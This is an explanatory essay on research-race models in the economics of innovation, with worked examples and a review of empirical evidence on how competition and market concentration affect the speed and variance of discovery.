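# Research races: how the number of competitors affects the speed and variance of innovation

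## What is a research race, and what does it mean for progress to be lumpy?

A research race is a model from the economics of innovation. Several firms spend money pursuing the same discovery without knowing when they will succeed, and the first to succeed wins a prize, usually a patent or the profits of being alone in a new market. Economists began building such models in the late 1970s to study mathematically an old question, whether an industry with many rivals invents faster than one with few. The models also bear on whether an industry advances in many small steps or in a few large ones with long waits between them.

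Two traditions in economics disagree about whether competition speeds up innovation. One goes back to Adam Smith and holds that governments should restrain monopolies and let rivals in. The other goes back to Joseph Schumpeter, who argued in the 1930s and 1940s that entrepreneurs innovate because they hope to win a temporary monopoly, which lasts until the next innovator takes it from them. On his view, a government that kept every market crowded would remove that incentive. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, began from this conflict and modelled a race between identical firms. Belleflamme (2014), in *Patent races*, traces a vast literature back to that model and to a paper that Lee and Wilde published in 1980.

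### How a race works

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed for a patent on the telephone. Bell got the patent and built a famous company on it, while Gray got very little. Loury's model resembles a simplified version of this race, with *n* identical firms. Each firm decides once, at the start, how much to spend, and its completion date is random. Spending more makes the expected date earlier, but no amount guarantees an earlier date. The firm that finishes first wins a prize of fixed value, and the others get nothing.

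Economists use the hazard rate to describe how a firm's research spending affects when it succeeds. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a firm succeeds, given that it has not yet done so. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the field, remarks that "success rate" would be the better name. In Loury's model, a firm's hazard rate *h* depends on its initial spending and stays constant afterward. The probability that the firm has succeeded by time *t* is then 1 − e^(−*ht*), so the time to success follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/*h*.

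If a firm's hazard of success is 0.5 a year, its average wait is two years. Its chance of succeeding in the first year is 39% rather than 50%, because the hazard applies at each moment only if the firm is still waiting. The chance of success reaches 63% by the end of the second year and 86% by the end of the fourth, and about one time in twenty the firm is still at work after six years. Half of all waits end within about 17 months, but a minority of very long ones pull the average up to two years.

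The exponential wait is what Gilbert calls "memory-less". A firm that has worked for three years without success still has, on average, two years to go, as it did on the first day, so its past work gives it no lead over a rival who is just starting. This assumption is acceptable when each trial is an independent draw, but much less so when a firm builds up knowledge as it works. Gilbert judges that it may be a reasonable approximation in some industries, and economists have since built models of races in which experience counts.

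The same property makes the arithmetic of many firms easy. If the firms' successes are independent of one another, their hazards add up. With a hazard of 0.5 for each firm:

| Firms | Total hazard per year | Average wait for the first success | Chance of a success within a year | Each firm's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 years | 39% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 year | 63% | 50% |
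| 4 | 2 | 6 months | 86% | 25% |
| 8 | 4 | 3 months | 98% | 12.5% |

A firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total hazard, regardless of when the discovery comes. Gilbert uses this to correct the common intuition that a dominant firm will probably make the next innovation. Suppose hazards are proportional to spending, and an established firm spends twice as much as each of its eight challengers. The established firm is more likely to win than any single challenger, but its chance is only 20%, so there is an 80% chance that a challenger wins.

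The table holds each firm's effort constant as rivals enter. But a firm with seven rivals has only a small chance of winning the prize, so it may spend less than it would alone. If it does, the total hazard rises by less than the table shows.

Firms in a race also value the discovery differently from society as a whole. If one firm succeeds in March and a rival would have succeeded in June, the winner collects the whole prize, but society only gains the discovery three months sooner. *Distributional Competition* (2026) attributes the gap between private and public interest to this difference. In its model, each firm chooses a probability distribution over breakthrough dates, including the possibility of never succeeding, and so chooses how risky its research is. Belleflamme describes the common worry that many contenders spend money to reach the same target and all but one get nothing for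 it. He adds that when contenders have different ideas about how to reach the target, extra entrants raise the chance that someone gets there.

Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation*, estimated how common races are by looking for pairs of American patent applications filed at nearly the same time, in which the examiner had rejected claims in the later one because the earlier one already covered them. By this measure, 10 to 11% of all patents were in a race. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses any race that one side gave up early. The races it does find are less clear-cut than those in Loury's model. Two firms rarely invent exactly the same thing, and the loser commonly gets a patent with narrower claims. A firm can also keep working without knowing it has lost, because the patent office publishes an application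 no sooner than 18 months after filing. In slides from 2019, Thompson and Kuhn replaced the theorists' "winner takes all" with "winner takes more". Winners went on to do 14% more related research than losers, and a loser, according to MIT Sloan, is almost three times as likely to abandon the invention.

### Four things that "more competition" can mean

The simplest meaning of more competition is more firms. But the number of firms leaves out their size, so economists also measure concentration, often by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. Ten equal firms give a sum of 0.10. If one of the ten holds 91% of the market and the others hold 1% each, the sum is 0.83, close to the 1 of a pure monopoly.

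Another meaning is more independent attempts, that is, research efforts whose successes and failures are unrelated. The table above assumed that each firm makes exactly one. Gilbert cautions that fewer firms does not necessarily mean fewer research paths, since one firm can pursue several, though in practice it may struggle to. Andrew Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, wanted to keep two rival microprocessor designs going but eventually dropped one because doing both was too difficult. Several firms may also duplicate effort by following the same path. Suppose any given approach has a 50% chance of being workable. Four firms on four unrelated approaches have a 94% chance that at least one can work, compared with 50% if they all follow the same approach, whatever they spend.

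Adding firms to a race can raise total spending even as each firm spends less. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) models a stylised competition for a prize worth 1, in which a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. When all firms choose at once, two firms spend 0.25 each and 0.5 in total, while ten spend 0.09 each and 0.9 in total. Whether firms can see what others have spent affects the total more than the number of firms does. If firms move one after another and can see earlier spending, five of them together outspend 24 that choose at once, because early movers spend heavily to discourage later ones. Higher spending need not bring more progress, either. Gilbert shows that where no patent keeps rivals out, an industry with more firms can spend more in total but cut its production costs by less, since each firm pays separately to learn the same thing.

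Competition also varies in intensity, meaning how strongly rivals erode each other's profits in the product market, whatever their number. Two airlines on one route may compete harder than ten bakeries in ten villages. Vives (2008), in *Innovation and Competitive Pressure*, separates intensity from the number of firms in a family of theoretical models. With more firms, each spends less on cutting its costs, because a firm with a smaller share of the market has fewer units on which to benefit from a lower cost. When customers find products easier to substitute for one another, each firm spends more, provided that average demand for each variety does not shrink. Economists can therefore correctly report opposite effects of "competition" on research, depending on which kind they mean.

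### Three things that "variance" can mean

"Variance" is just as slippery, and an answer about one kind need not hold for the others.

One kind is uncertainty about the date of a single discovery. For an exponential wait, the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, equals the average. Going from one firm to four in the table cuts both from two years to six months. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, is 1 in every row. Adding firms therefore makes the date more predictable in months, but not in proportion to the average wait.

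Progress is lumpy when a large share of it arrives in very few steps. Suppose the frontier, the best performance anyone has reached at a given date, rises by 100 points in ten years. It might rise in 100 steps of one point, or in 30 steps of one point and a single step of 70. The average speed is the same in both cases, but the second is lumpy. The term in this sense comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who was arguing on his blog Overcoming Bias in 2018 about whether one AI project could leave all others behind. He defined lumpy progress as progress that arrives "in unusually fewer larger packages rather than in the usual many smaller packages". According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks most innovation consists of many little things, with a bigger one once in a while.

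A plain research race can't be used to study lumpiness in this sense, because it contains only one discovery. All of its progress comes in one step, and adding firms brings that step forward without making it smaller. Studying lumpiness requires a long series of discoveries of different sizes and a way to measure them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures an advance by how many years of earlier progress it equals. If a record had been rising by five points a year and a new machine beats it by 50, that is a ten-year jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds that jumps much larger than that are rare in the history of technology, at least on measures that people naturally care about. The choice of measure matters a lot. A reader who commented under Hanson's post gave the atomic bomb as an example. Many small improvements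 led up to it, but the largest nuclear explosion anyone could make stayed at zero until it jumped to 22 kilotons. That history looks smooth if we count improvements, but extremely lumpy if we measure explosive yield.

The remaining kind of variance is the gap between the leader and the rest. Hanson tied it to step size, since a team that finds a big lump might jump far ahead of the others. But the gap also depends on whether advances are kept secret. A large advance opens no gap if its inventor publishes it immediately, and a firm can build a wide lead through many small advances that it keeps to itself.

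Even with the steps held equal, adding firms brings the runner-up closer to the winner and leaves the slowest firm further behind. In the earlier example, each firm has a hazard of 0.5. If the losers carry on until they too succeed, as real firms often do, the winner of a two-firm race finishes on average two years ahead of the other. With four firms, the runner-up finishes on average only eight months after the winner, because three firms are still trying, but the last finishes more than three and a half years after the winner.

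## In theory, does adding competitors bring a discovery sooner?

Four firms finish four times as fast as one if each works as hard as a lone firm would. But firms choose how hard to work, and the payoff from that effort depends on the number of rivals. Loury (1979) modeled that choice, and Lee and Wilde (1980) changed only how a firm pays for its research in his model. In both models, a race with more firms ends sooner on average. But as rivals enter, each firm spends less in Loury's model and more in Lee and Wilde's.

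### What a place in the race is worth

Take a firm with a hazard of *h* per year, whose rivals' hazards add up to *a*. The prize is worth *V* on the day a firm wins it, and the interest rate is *r*, so a prize that comes later is worth less today. At time *t* the race is still open with probability e^(−(*a*+*h*)*t*). If it is open, the firm wins in the next short interval d*t* with probability *h*·d*t*, and a prize won then is worth *V*e^(−*rt*) today. Adding this up over all future dates gives the firm's expected prize:

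*Vh* / (*r* + *a* + *h*)

A firm's expected winnings, discounted to the present, equal the prize multiplied by the firm's share of the total hazard, with the interest rate added to that total as if it were another rival's hazard. With a $10 million prize, 10% interest and one equally strong rival, a firm with a hazard of 1 expects 10 × 1/2.1, or $4.76 million, slightly less than half the prize.

A firm's hazard depends on its research spending, *x*. In Loury's model, each extra dollar may at first raise the hazard by more than the one before, as when a laboratory needs a minimum of equipment before it is much use, but beyond some point each extra dollar raises it by less. No firm can be ahead in either model, because the hazard depends on current or initial spending and not on accumulated progress. Races in which a firm can build a lead work differently.

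### Paying once, or paying until someone wins

In Loury's model the firm pays *x* once, at the start, and its expected profit is

*Vh* / (*r* + *a* + *h*) − *x*

A firm spends until the last dollar adds only a dollar to its expected prize. One more unit of hazard adds *V*(*r* + *a*) / (*r* + *a* + *h*)² to that prize, where *V* is the prize's value, *r* the interest rate, *a* the rivals' total hazard and *h* the firm's own. Rivals' hazard in the numerator raises this amount, because a slow firm can lose the whole prize to a rival, whereas a firm with no rivals loses only some interest by being slow. In the denominator it lowers the amount, because each unit of hazard becomes a smaller share of the total. The second effect is larger once *r* + *a* exceeds *h*. Among identical firms, one rival is enough for that, because its hazard equals the firm's own and the interest rate is positive. Once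 there are two firms, each new entrant lowers what every firm spends.

Lee and Wilde's firm pays *x* per year and stops paying when anyone wins. They also include a fixed entry cost, which can be left out here. More rivals now shorten the period over which the firm pays, so its expected bill is *x* / (*r* + *a* + *h*) and its expected profit is

(*Vh* − *x*) / (*r* + *a* + *h*)

This amount, *W*, is the value of still being in the race. A firm that succeeds collects *V* but gives up *W*, because the race is over, so its net gain from success is *V* − *W*. New rivals make it more likely that another firm will win first, which lowers *W*. The prize *V* is unchanged, so the net gain rises and the firm spends more to win.

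Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, explains the difference through costs. In Loury's model, a firm spends its whole budget even if it loses early, so more rivals reduce its expected reward but not its expected cost. In Lee and Wilde's model, more rivals reduce both.

### A worked case

Let the prize be $10 million and the interest rate 10%, and let the hazard be the square root of spending in millions. One million dollars then buys a hazard of 1, and four million buys 2. Spending is *h*², so one more unit of hazard costs 2*h*. In Loury's model, with *n* identical firms, each firm's best choice satisfies

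10(0.1 + (*n* − 1)*h*) = 2*h*(0.1 + *nh*)²

With two firms, the solution is *h* = 1.117, and both sides equal 12.17. With five firms, it is *h* = 0.887, and both sides equal 36.48.

In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm sets its hazard at half of *V* − *W*, where *V* is the prize, here $10 million, and *W* is the value of a place in the race. With two firms, *W* is $3.27 million and each firm's hazard is 3.37. With five firms, *W* falls to $1.11 million and the hazard rises to 4.45.

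| Firms | Loury: each firm's hazard | Loury: average wait | Lee and Wilde: each firm's hazard | Lee and Wilde: average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 501 days | 0.90 | 403 days |
| 2 | 1.12 | 163 days | 3.37 | 54 days |
| 5 | 0.89 | 82 days | 4.45 | 16 days |
| 10 | 0.67 | 55 days | 4.74 | 8 days |

The waits can be compared from row to row but not between the two models, because a million dollars once is different from a million dollars a year. In Loury's model, going from two firms to five would cut the wait to 65 days if each firm kept its effort constant. Each firm reduces its effort, however, so the wait falls only to 82 days. In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm increases its effort, and the wait falls by more than two-thirds.

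The second firm makes the largest difference in both models. In Loury's, it even raises effort per firm, from 0.73 to 1.12, because a firm alone has little reason to hurry. The decline in effort per firm that Loury proved starts with the third firm. His result that entry brings the discovery sooner also requires a stability condition, which is that when one firm raises its spending slightly, the others cut theirs by only a little. Otherwise the cuts could cancel the gain from entry.

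Total spending grows with the number of firms in both models, but much more slowly than the number of firms. In Loury's model, it rises from $2.5 million with two firms to $3.9 million with five. In Lee and Wilde's, five firms together spend more than four times as much per year as two, but the race ends so much sooner that expected total spending rises only from $3.3 million to $4.4 million. As the number of firms grows without limit, total spending in both models approaches $5 million, half the prize.

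Reinganum finds Lee and Wilde's assumption that firms pay for research as they go more realistic, since a firm can and would stop paying when a rival gets a watertight patent. That seems right for salaries but less convincing for specialised equipment that nobody else wants. A firm may also keep paying after it has lost the race, while the winner's patent application is still secret. Real races probably lie between the two models, so it is hard to predict whether adding competitors raises or lowers effort per firm. The prediction of an earlier discovery is more secure because it holds in both models.

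The speedup from adding competitors depends on the winner keeping the prize. In Reinganum's model, firms can adjust their spending over time and give up at a final date, and imitators can collect a reward as soon as anyone succeeds. If a patent shuts imitators out, each firm's effort at every moment before the final date rises with the number of rivals, as in Lee and Wilde. If imitators earn as much as the innovator, all the racers split the market afterwards. In Reinganum's example, each of *n* firms then earns 4/(*n* + 1)² of what a patent would be worth, which is 44% with two firms and 11% with five. Each firm's effort falls as firms are added, and her formula implies that total effort falls too, so in this case the discovery comes later.

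### Sooner, but relatively no more predictable

The coefficient of variation stays at 1 as firms join a race, whether or not they adjust their effort. The firms' hazards add up, so the first success arrives exactly as it would for one firm with the total hazard, *H*. The average wait is 1/*H* and the average of the squared wait is 2/*H*², so the variance is 2/*H*² − 1/*H*² = 1/*H*². The standard deviation is therefore 1/*H*, which equals the average wait for any *H*.

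Entry, a bigger prize and cheaper research can therefore all change the average wait without changing how much the wait varies relative to that average. In every such race, the discovery has a 10% chance of coming within about a tenth of the average wait and a 10% chance of taking more than 2.3 times the average. In Loury's model, that range is 17 days to more than a year with two firms, and 9 to 190 days with five. Adding firms therefore doesn't help a forecaster give a narrower range as a multiple of the average.

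This result depends on the constant hazard. Suppose instead that no firm can finish in under six months, however much it spends, and that the same random waits start only then. The average wait becomes 346 days with two firms and 265 with five, while the standard deviations are still 163 and 82 days. The coefficient of variation falls from 0.47 with two firms to 0.31 with five. Extra rivals make the date relatively more predictable in this case because they shorten the random part of the wait but not the fixed six months.

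### Can there be too many firms in a race?

A faster race can still be wasteful, because the winner collects the whole prize while society gains only by getting the discovery sooner. If the discovery is worth $10 million to society and the prize is the same amount, getting it three months sooner is worth about $250,000 to society at 10% interest. But a firm deciding how much to spend weighs its costs against the full $10 million, even though most of what it could win would otherwise go to a rival.

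Loury shows that, for any given number of firms, this leads each firm to spend more than an imaginary planner seeking the best total result would choose. In the worked case with two laboratories, the planner would give each a hazard of 0.47, compared with 1.12 in the race, and the average wait would be 13 months instead of five. With five laboratories, the planner would choose 0.26 each, compared with 0.89 in the race.

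Too many firms also enter the race. When each extra dollar always adds less hazard than the one before, as in the worked case, every firm expects some profit however many there are, so firms keep entering without limit. If each firm must also pay $1 million to open a laboratory, five enter. Each expects $1.17 million before that fee, and a sixth firm would lower the figure to $0.95 million. Five firms make the discovery about 14 months sooner than a single firm would, which is worth about $1 million at 10% interest, but they spend $7.4 million more.

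The five firms' laboratories are also too small. In this example, the cost per unit of hazard is lowest in a laboratory with a hazard of 1, but each firm's has a hazard of only 0.89. Loury called this excess capacity. It is the other conclusion that Lee and Wilde overturned, because firms that pay for research as they go work past the cheapest scale. Loury's other two findings of excess still hold when firms pay this way.

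How bad the excess is depends heavily on the assumption that the prize equals the discovery's whole value to society. Buyers often gain a lot that the inventor can't charge them for. In this example, five firms would be better than one if the discovery were worth more than about $75 million to society, 7.5 times the prize.

Tandon (1983), in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, found that firms may overinvest even when research can fail, when its costs increase, and when an inventor can't keep all the gains. Some duplication is worth paying for, since a second attempt may succeed where the first fails, but firms may fund too many attempts. For example, if a discovery is worth $100 million and each $20 million project has an independent 50% chance of making it, the first project adds $50 million of expected value, the second $25 million and the third $12.5 million.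 Only the first two are worth their cost to society.

If separate firms run one project each and the prize goes to one of the successful firms at random, as it roughly does when they race to the patent office, each firm can expect an equal share of the total expected prize. That share is $37.5 million with two firms, $29.2 million with three and $23.4 million with four. A fifth firm would not cover its $20 million cost, so four firms enter, and the last two together spend $40 million to add $18.75 million of value. Tandon adds that when firms can discover different things, an industry may produce too much knowledge in total even though each firm does less research than would be best for society.

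### When the number of firms makes no difference

In the models so far, each firm runs a single project, so adding a firm also adds an attempt. Sah and Stiglitz (1987), in *The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms*, let each firm run more than one project and found conditions under which the number of firms has no effect on research.

Their earlier working paper, *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* (1986), sets out the argument most fully. A firm may run any number of projects aimed at the same innovation. Each project succeeds or fails, and its chance of success depends on the effort the firm puts into it. If only one firm succeeds, it makes a profit. If two or more succeed, they undercut each other's prices until none makes a profit, which economists call Bertrand competition. A project is therefore profitable only if every other firm fails.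 A firm also gains nothing from a second successful project, because it already has the innovation.

Under these rules, the gain from adding a project doesn't depend on who owns the others. In the example with $20 million projects, if a lone success earns the full $100 million, a single firm runs two projects, because the second adds an expected $25 million and a third would add only $12.5 million. If two firms run one each, either would also gain only $12.5 million from another project, since it would matter only if both existing ones failed. Ten firms would also run two projects in total, with eight firms running none. The chance of a discovery is 75% in each case.

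In the simpler version of the model, a larger prize leads firms to start more projects, but it doesn't make them work harder on each one either, because the best effort per project depends only on the technology.

The number of firms still matters to customers. If one firm runs both projects, it has a monopoly whenever it succeeds. If two firms run one each, there is a one in four chance that both succeed and the price falls to cost. More firms therefore mean lower profits and larger gains for buyers, even though the odds of a discovery are the same. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that it is best for each firm to run only one project when extra firms cost nothing to set up and the innovation lowers the cost of an existing product.

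Sah and Stiglitz also disagree with Loury about the amount of research. In their model, firms choose projects efficiently for what they spend, but they spend too little. If a lone success could earn only $60 million of the $100 million, the second project's expected earnings would be $15 million and nobody would run it, although it would still be worthwhile for society. The conclusions differ because the models have different rules about who earns what. Loury's firms do too much research because they can take a prize that would otherwise have gone to a rival. Sah and Stiglitz's firms earn nothing when a rival also succeeds, and they can't collect everything the discovery is worth to its buyers.

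Besides the price war, the invariance assumes that projects within a firm don't help each other and that no firm has run into a limit on its projects, such as a shortage of credit. If some firms have, Sah and Stiglitz can show only that the same set of projects remains one possible outcome, provided that the firms can still carry it out between them. The projects need not succeed or fail independently. Sah and Stiglitz warn that their comparison between private and social returns will not generally carry over to other forms of competition, such as Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price stays above cost. Their model also has no dates, although they say these would be easy to add, so it directly establishes only the chance of a discovery, not its speed.

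Iidaka (2000), in *A Note on the 'Invariance of Market Innovation'*, disputed Sah and Stiglitz's claim that the strong form of their result holds in a wide range of situations. An obvious assumption to question is the price war between successful firms. If the prize instead goes to one successful project at random, a single firm still runs two projects, but two firms run three in total and four firms run four. A firm with rivals now has an extra reason to run a second project, since it might take the prize from one of them. The number of firms then affects the amount of research even though each firm is free to run several projects.

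A merger may cut the number of firms without cutting the number of attempts, a possibility that Loury's framework can't represent. How often this happens depends on whether large firms run several attempts at the same problem. Intel's trouble in keeping two microprocessor designs going suggests that some find this difficult.

### Firms that choose their own odds

In the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, firms can spend more to raise their hazard rate, but the time to discovery always follows an exponential distribution. Mark Whitmeyer's *Distributional Competition* instead lets each firm choose its probability of having succeeded by every possible deadline, with better odds costing more. Raising the chance of success in the first year also raises the chance of having succeeded by every later deadline, so early success costs most. The marginal cost can rise as the firm improves its odds,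 which discourages haste in a way that costs proportional to probabilities do not.

Whitmeyer compares the race with the choice of a planner who must give every firm the same odds. By any date, each racing firm is at least as likely to have succeeded as it would be under the planner. The race therefore produces discoveries too early by the planner's standard, and Loury's finding that firms try too hard does not depend on his assumption that waiting times are exponentially distributed.

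Whitmeyer's planner values the discovery at exactly the prize, which leaves out any further gains to buyers that could justify some or all of the haste. Requiring the same odds for every firm also rules out giving one laboratory a safe project and another a long shot. The theorem holds the number of firms fixed, so it shows that a given set of rivals hurries more than the planner would like, but not how much sooner the discovery would come if another firm joined. It compares dates but not their spread, so the racing firms' dates could be more or less predictable than the planner's.

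## What does the evidence say about market concentration and the rate of innovation?

In the race models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, no firm earns anything until one makes the discovery, and the winner then keeps the whole prize. In practice, most firms that do research already sell something, and successful inventors attract imitators. Economists have argued for decades over how these two facts change the effect of competition, in a debate still named after Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow.

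### Profits before and profits after

In 1942 Schumpeter traced the most conspicuous progress to "the large concerns" rather than to small firms in open competition. He thought firms funded research because they hoped to gain a temporary monopoly. Arrow argued in 1962 that a firm which already has a monopoly has "a strong disincentive to further innovation", because it earns good profits without innovating.

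A firm's gain from an innovation is its profit afterward minus the profit it would have earned anyway. Suppose a new process would let its owner earn $10 million a year. A monopolist already earning $6 million with the old process would gain $4 million, while a firm in a crowded market where price wars have eliminated profits would gain the full $10 million. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace its old ones. But if rivals in the crowded market copy the process so fast that the inventor earns only $1 million, the inventor gains less than the monopolist would, and Schumpeter's view that market power encourages innovation holds in that market.

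Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, argues that the two views are compatible. Competition before an innovation strengthens the incentive to innovate because a firm has little profit to lose, while competition afterward weakens it because the firm has little profit to gain. Arrow acknowledged that a monopolist may capture more of an invention's value than a competitive firm does, but argued that the monopolist's existing profits must be subtracted. He also assumed that the monopolist faces no threat from rivals. A monopolist that expects a rival to introduce the new process stands to lose its $6 million, so it has a reason to innovate first.

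Shapiro, an economist at Berkeley with experience of antitrust enforcement, asks whether a firm can win profitable sales from its rivals by offering customers something better, whether it can keep those gains, and whether it owns or can combine the assets it needs to innovate. He asks these questions in place of how many firms there should be, and none of them is directly about concentration. The research race models assume that the first two conditions hold, since every sale is open to the winner and nobody can imitate it. This is one reason to expect real industries to respond less predictably to an extra competitor than the industry in Loury's model.

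### Escaping competition

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) is probably the best-known evidence in this field. It puts both effects into one model and tests it on British firms.

The model has many industries with two firms each. In some industries the two firms have equally good technology and are called "neck and neck". In the others one firm is a step ahead. The leader can't get further ahead, because the laggard copies the old technology as soon as the leader improves on it, so leaders do no research. A leader earns a profit of π and a laggard earns nothing. Two level firms each earn between zero, if they fight a price war, and half of π, if they collude perfectly. More competition in this model means less collusion between level firms, and the number of firms never changes.

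A level firm that gets ahead gains the difference between π and what it earns now, so fiercer competition makes getting ahead more valuable. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. A laggard that catches up gains only what level firms earn, so fiercer competition makes catching up less valuable, which is Schumpeter's effect. Let *d* be the share of π that a level firm gains by moving ahead, from ½ under perfect collusion to 1 in a price war. Let *c* be the hazard with which a laggard catches up by copying alone. If research that produces a hazard of *n* costs *n*²/2, and firms don't discount the future, each level firm chooses a hazard of

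*a* = √(*c*² + 2*d*π) − *c*

and a laggard chooses

*b* = √(*c*² + *a*² + 2π) − *c* − *a*

More competition raises *a*, and a higher *a* lowers *b*. It also changes how long industries spend in each condition. Level firms that work hard soon break the tie, and discouraged laggards take a long time to restore it, so fierce competition leaves more industries with a leader and a laggard at any moment. That gives the Schumpeterian effect more weight just as competition becomes intense. When π is 0.5 and *c* is 0.3, the model works out as follows:

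| Profit of each level firm, as a share of π | Research hazard of each level firm | Research hazard of a laggard | Share of time with one firm ahead | Steps per year, including copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (perfect collusion) | 0.47 | 0.38 | 58% | 0.785 |
| 27.5% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 67% | 0.804 |
| 0% (price war) | 0.74 | 0.24 | 73% | 0.790 |

The last column has the inverted U that made the paper famous, though in this example the peak is only about 2% above either end. The shape also depends on how easily laggards copy. If they can't copy at all, the total falls by 9% between perfect collusion and a price war. If *c* is 0.5, it rises by 12%. Aghion and colleagues prove that the curve can rise, fall or form an inverted U, so data without an inverted U don't refute the model.

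### British firms, 1973 to 1994

For their test, Aghion and colleagues matched 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange to their American patents and sorted them into 17 industries. They measured innovation as the average number of patents per firm, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited more often. They measured competition as one minus the average profit margin, where the margin is operating profit less the cost of capital, divided by sales. A value of 1 means that firms sell at cost, and 0.95 means an average margin of 5%. They avoided market shares because many British firms sold worldwide, so their shares of the British market meant little. The study therefore covers the intensity of competition and has no data on the number of firms, though people often cite it as if it did.

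Patenting rose with competition and then fell. The estimated coefficients put the peak at a competition level of 0.947, close to the median of 0.95, so roughly half of the observations lie on each side. They also imply that an industry at 0.90 would take out 36% fewer weighted patents than one at the peak, and an industry at 1 would take out 44% fewer. Aghion and colleagues found the same shape when they used research spending instead of patents, but the sample was much smaller and the result wasn't statistically significant.

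A plain correlation between margins and patents can mislead, because a successful inventor may drive out its rivals and widen its margins. To isolate the effect of competition on innovation, the study used policy changes that altered competition at different times in different industries and had little obvious connection with how inventive an industry was. These included Thatcher-era privatisations, the European single market, and remedies that Britain's merger authority imposed on industries such as brewing and telecoms. The relationship was still an inverted U, with a peak at about 0.94.

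The data also fitted the prediction that fierce competition widens the average gap between firms, because it leaves more industries with a leader and a laggard. Aghion and colleagues measured how far each firm's productivity was behind that of the best firm in its industry, and found that the gap grew with competition. Within an industry, a five-point fall in margins went with a gap about five percentage points wider. They expected some readers to find this surprising, since competition might be thought to narrow the gap by killing off the weakest firms. On this evidence, stronger product market competition makes firms less equal in technology even where it speeds up innovation.

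Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, reran the original analysis. He objected that the original curve was a quadratic, which must eventually fall if it levels off, and that it fitted the data poorly in the declining part. He replaced it with two joined straight lines, which could both have sloped upward. The new model still produced an inverted U, with a probability of over 99% that the slope was first positive and then negative. But this result depended on assuming, as the original did, that every industry follows a curve of the same shape. He also doubted whether profit margins and weighted patents measure competition and innovation well, and pointed out that the study compares margins with patents from the same year, although research takes time. The inverted U therefore seems to be a real feature of this dataset, but there are too few data to show whether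 any single industry follows it.

### Attempts to repeat it

American data have not produced the same curve, and the most direct attempt gave different results in its two versions. The working paper, *Competition and Innovation* (Hashmi, 2011), applied the British method to 7,789 listed American manufacturers in 116 industries between 1976 and 2001, and used foreign competition to isolate the effect of rivalry. It found that more competition went with more innovation throughout. The journal version (Hashmi, 2013) used exchange rates instead and found a mildly negative relationship.

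Each time, Hashmi reconciled his result with the British one by adjusting the model of Aghion and colleagues. To explain the positive result, he assumed that American industries were more neck and neck than British ones, but conceded that his data did not strongly support this. The average technology gap in that draft was 49% in both countries. To explain the negative result, he assumed that British industries were more neck and neck, and reported that his data supported this. If one theory can explain either sign by changing an assumption about how closely matched the firms are, the sign is little evidence for or against the theory. Hashmi also allowed that differences in data and samples might explain the contrast between the countries.

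The American and British data barely overlap. In Hashmi's 2011 draft, the competition measure averaged 0.76 for American industries and 0.95 for British ones, and the American values were spread about five times as widely. If the British curve extended to 0.76, an industry that moved there from the curve's peak would lose more than 99.9% of its patents. But American firms had nearly as many weighted patents as British ones. Either the two measures of margins mean different things or the British curve holds only for a narrow range of margins around 5%.

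The other results are just as mixed. According to Lefouili and Madio's 2024 review, *Market Structure and Investments*, Correa and Ornaghi (2014) found that innovation, measured by research intensity and productivity growth, rose with competition among American manufacturers. Askenazy and colleagues (2013) found the inverted U in France only among large firms, and the curve flattened when they included small ones. Beneito and colleagues (2017) found that innovation rose with competition among Spanish manufacturers between 1990 and 2006. They suggest that laggards close to bankruptcy innovate to survive, whereas in the British model competition discourages laggards from innovating. In a 2015 Spanish study, stronger competition went with more process improvements and fewer new products.

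The mechanism has better support than the curve. In an experiment that Lefouili and Madio describe, Aghion and colleagues (2018) matched people in pairs, let them invest in moving ahead, and controlled the degree of competition. When competition increased, level players invested more, laggards invested less, and more pairs ended up with a leader and a laggard. These results support each step of the argument but don't show where a real industry is on the curve.

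Chinese imports offer another test, because their growth had little to do with how inventive Western firms were. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen studied half a million firms in twelve European countries between 1996 and 2007. According to Hashmi, they found that Chinese competition led to more research, more patents, more use of information technology and higher productivity. Autor and colleagues (2020) found a negative effect on innovation in the United States, and Lefouili and Madio conclude that this line of research is also inconclusive. The British inverted U does not explain the difference, because American firms had wider margins and so should have been on the rising side of the curve, where more competition increases innovation.

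### Industries in which researchers can count the firms

Studies of a single industry avoid comparing industries as different as steel and software, and they can directly examine the effect of the number of firms. Most use a structural model. Researchers estimate firms' earnings and research costs from their past behaviour, then calculate how the same firms would behave if there were more or fewer of them. The results depend on the model as well as the data, because a single industry has few different market structures over its history.

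The clearest numbers come from the hard disk drive industry. According to Lefouili and Madio's review *Mergers and Investments* (2025, revised January 2026), Igami and Uetake (2020) modelled mergers, entry and exit in that industry from 1996 to 2016. They found that the incentive to innovate rose steeply from one firm to two or three, but responded much less to further entry from the fourth firm on. Their rule of thumb is that authorities should block mergers when three or fewer firms exist. The first rival also made the most difference in the worked races. Total research may still grow after the incentive levels off, because a fifth firm may bring its own programme.

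In the same industry, two mergers in 2012 reduced the number of manufacturers from five to three. Bennato and colleagues (2021) used the flash memory industry as a comparison and found that after the mergers, research spending rose, patents fell, and each patent attracted more citations. Lefouili and Madio mention less duplication and less defensive patenting as possible reasons for the fall in patents. The mergers therefore appear to have helped innovation if it is measured only by spending, but hurt it if it is measured only by patent counts.

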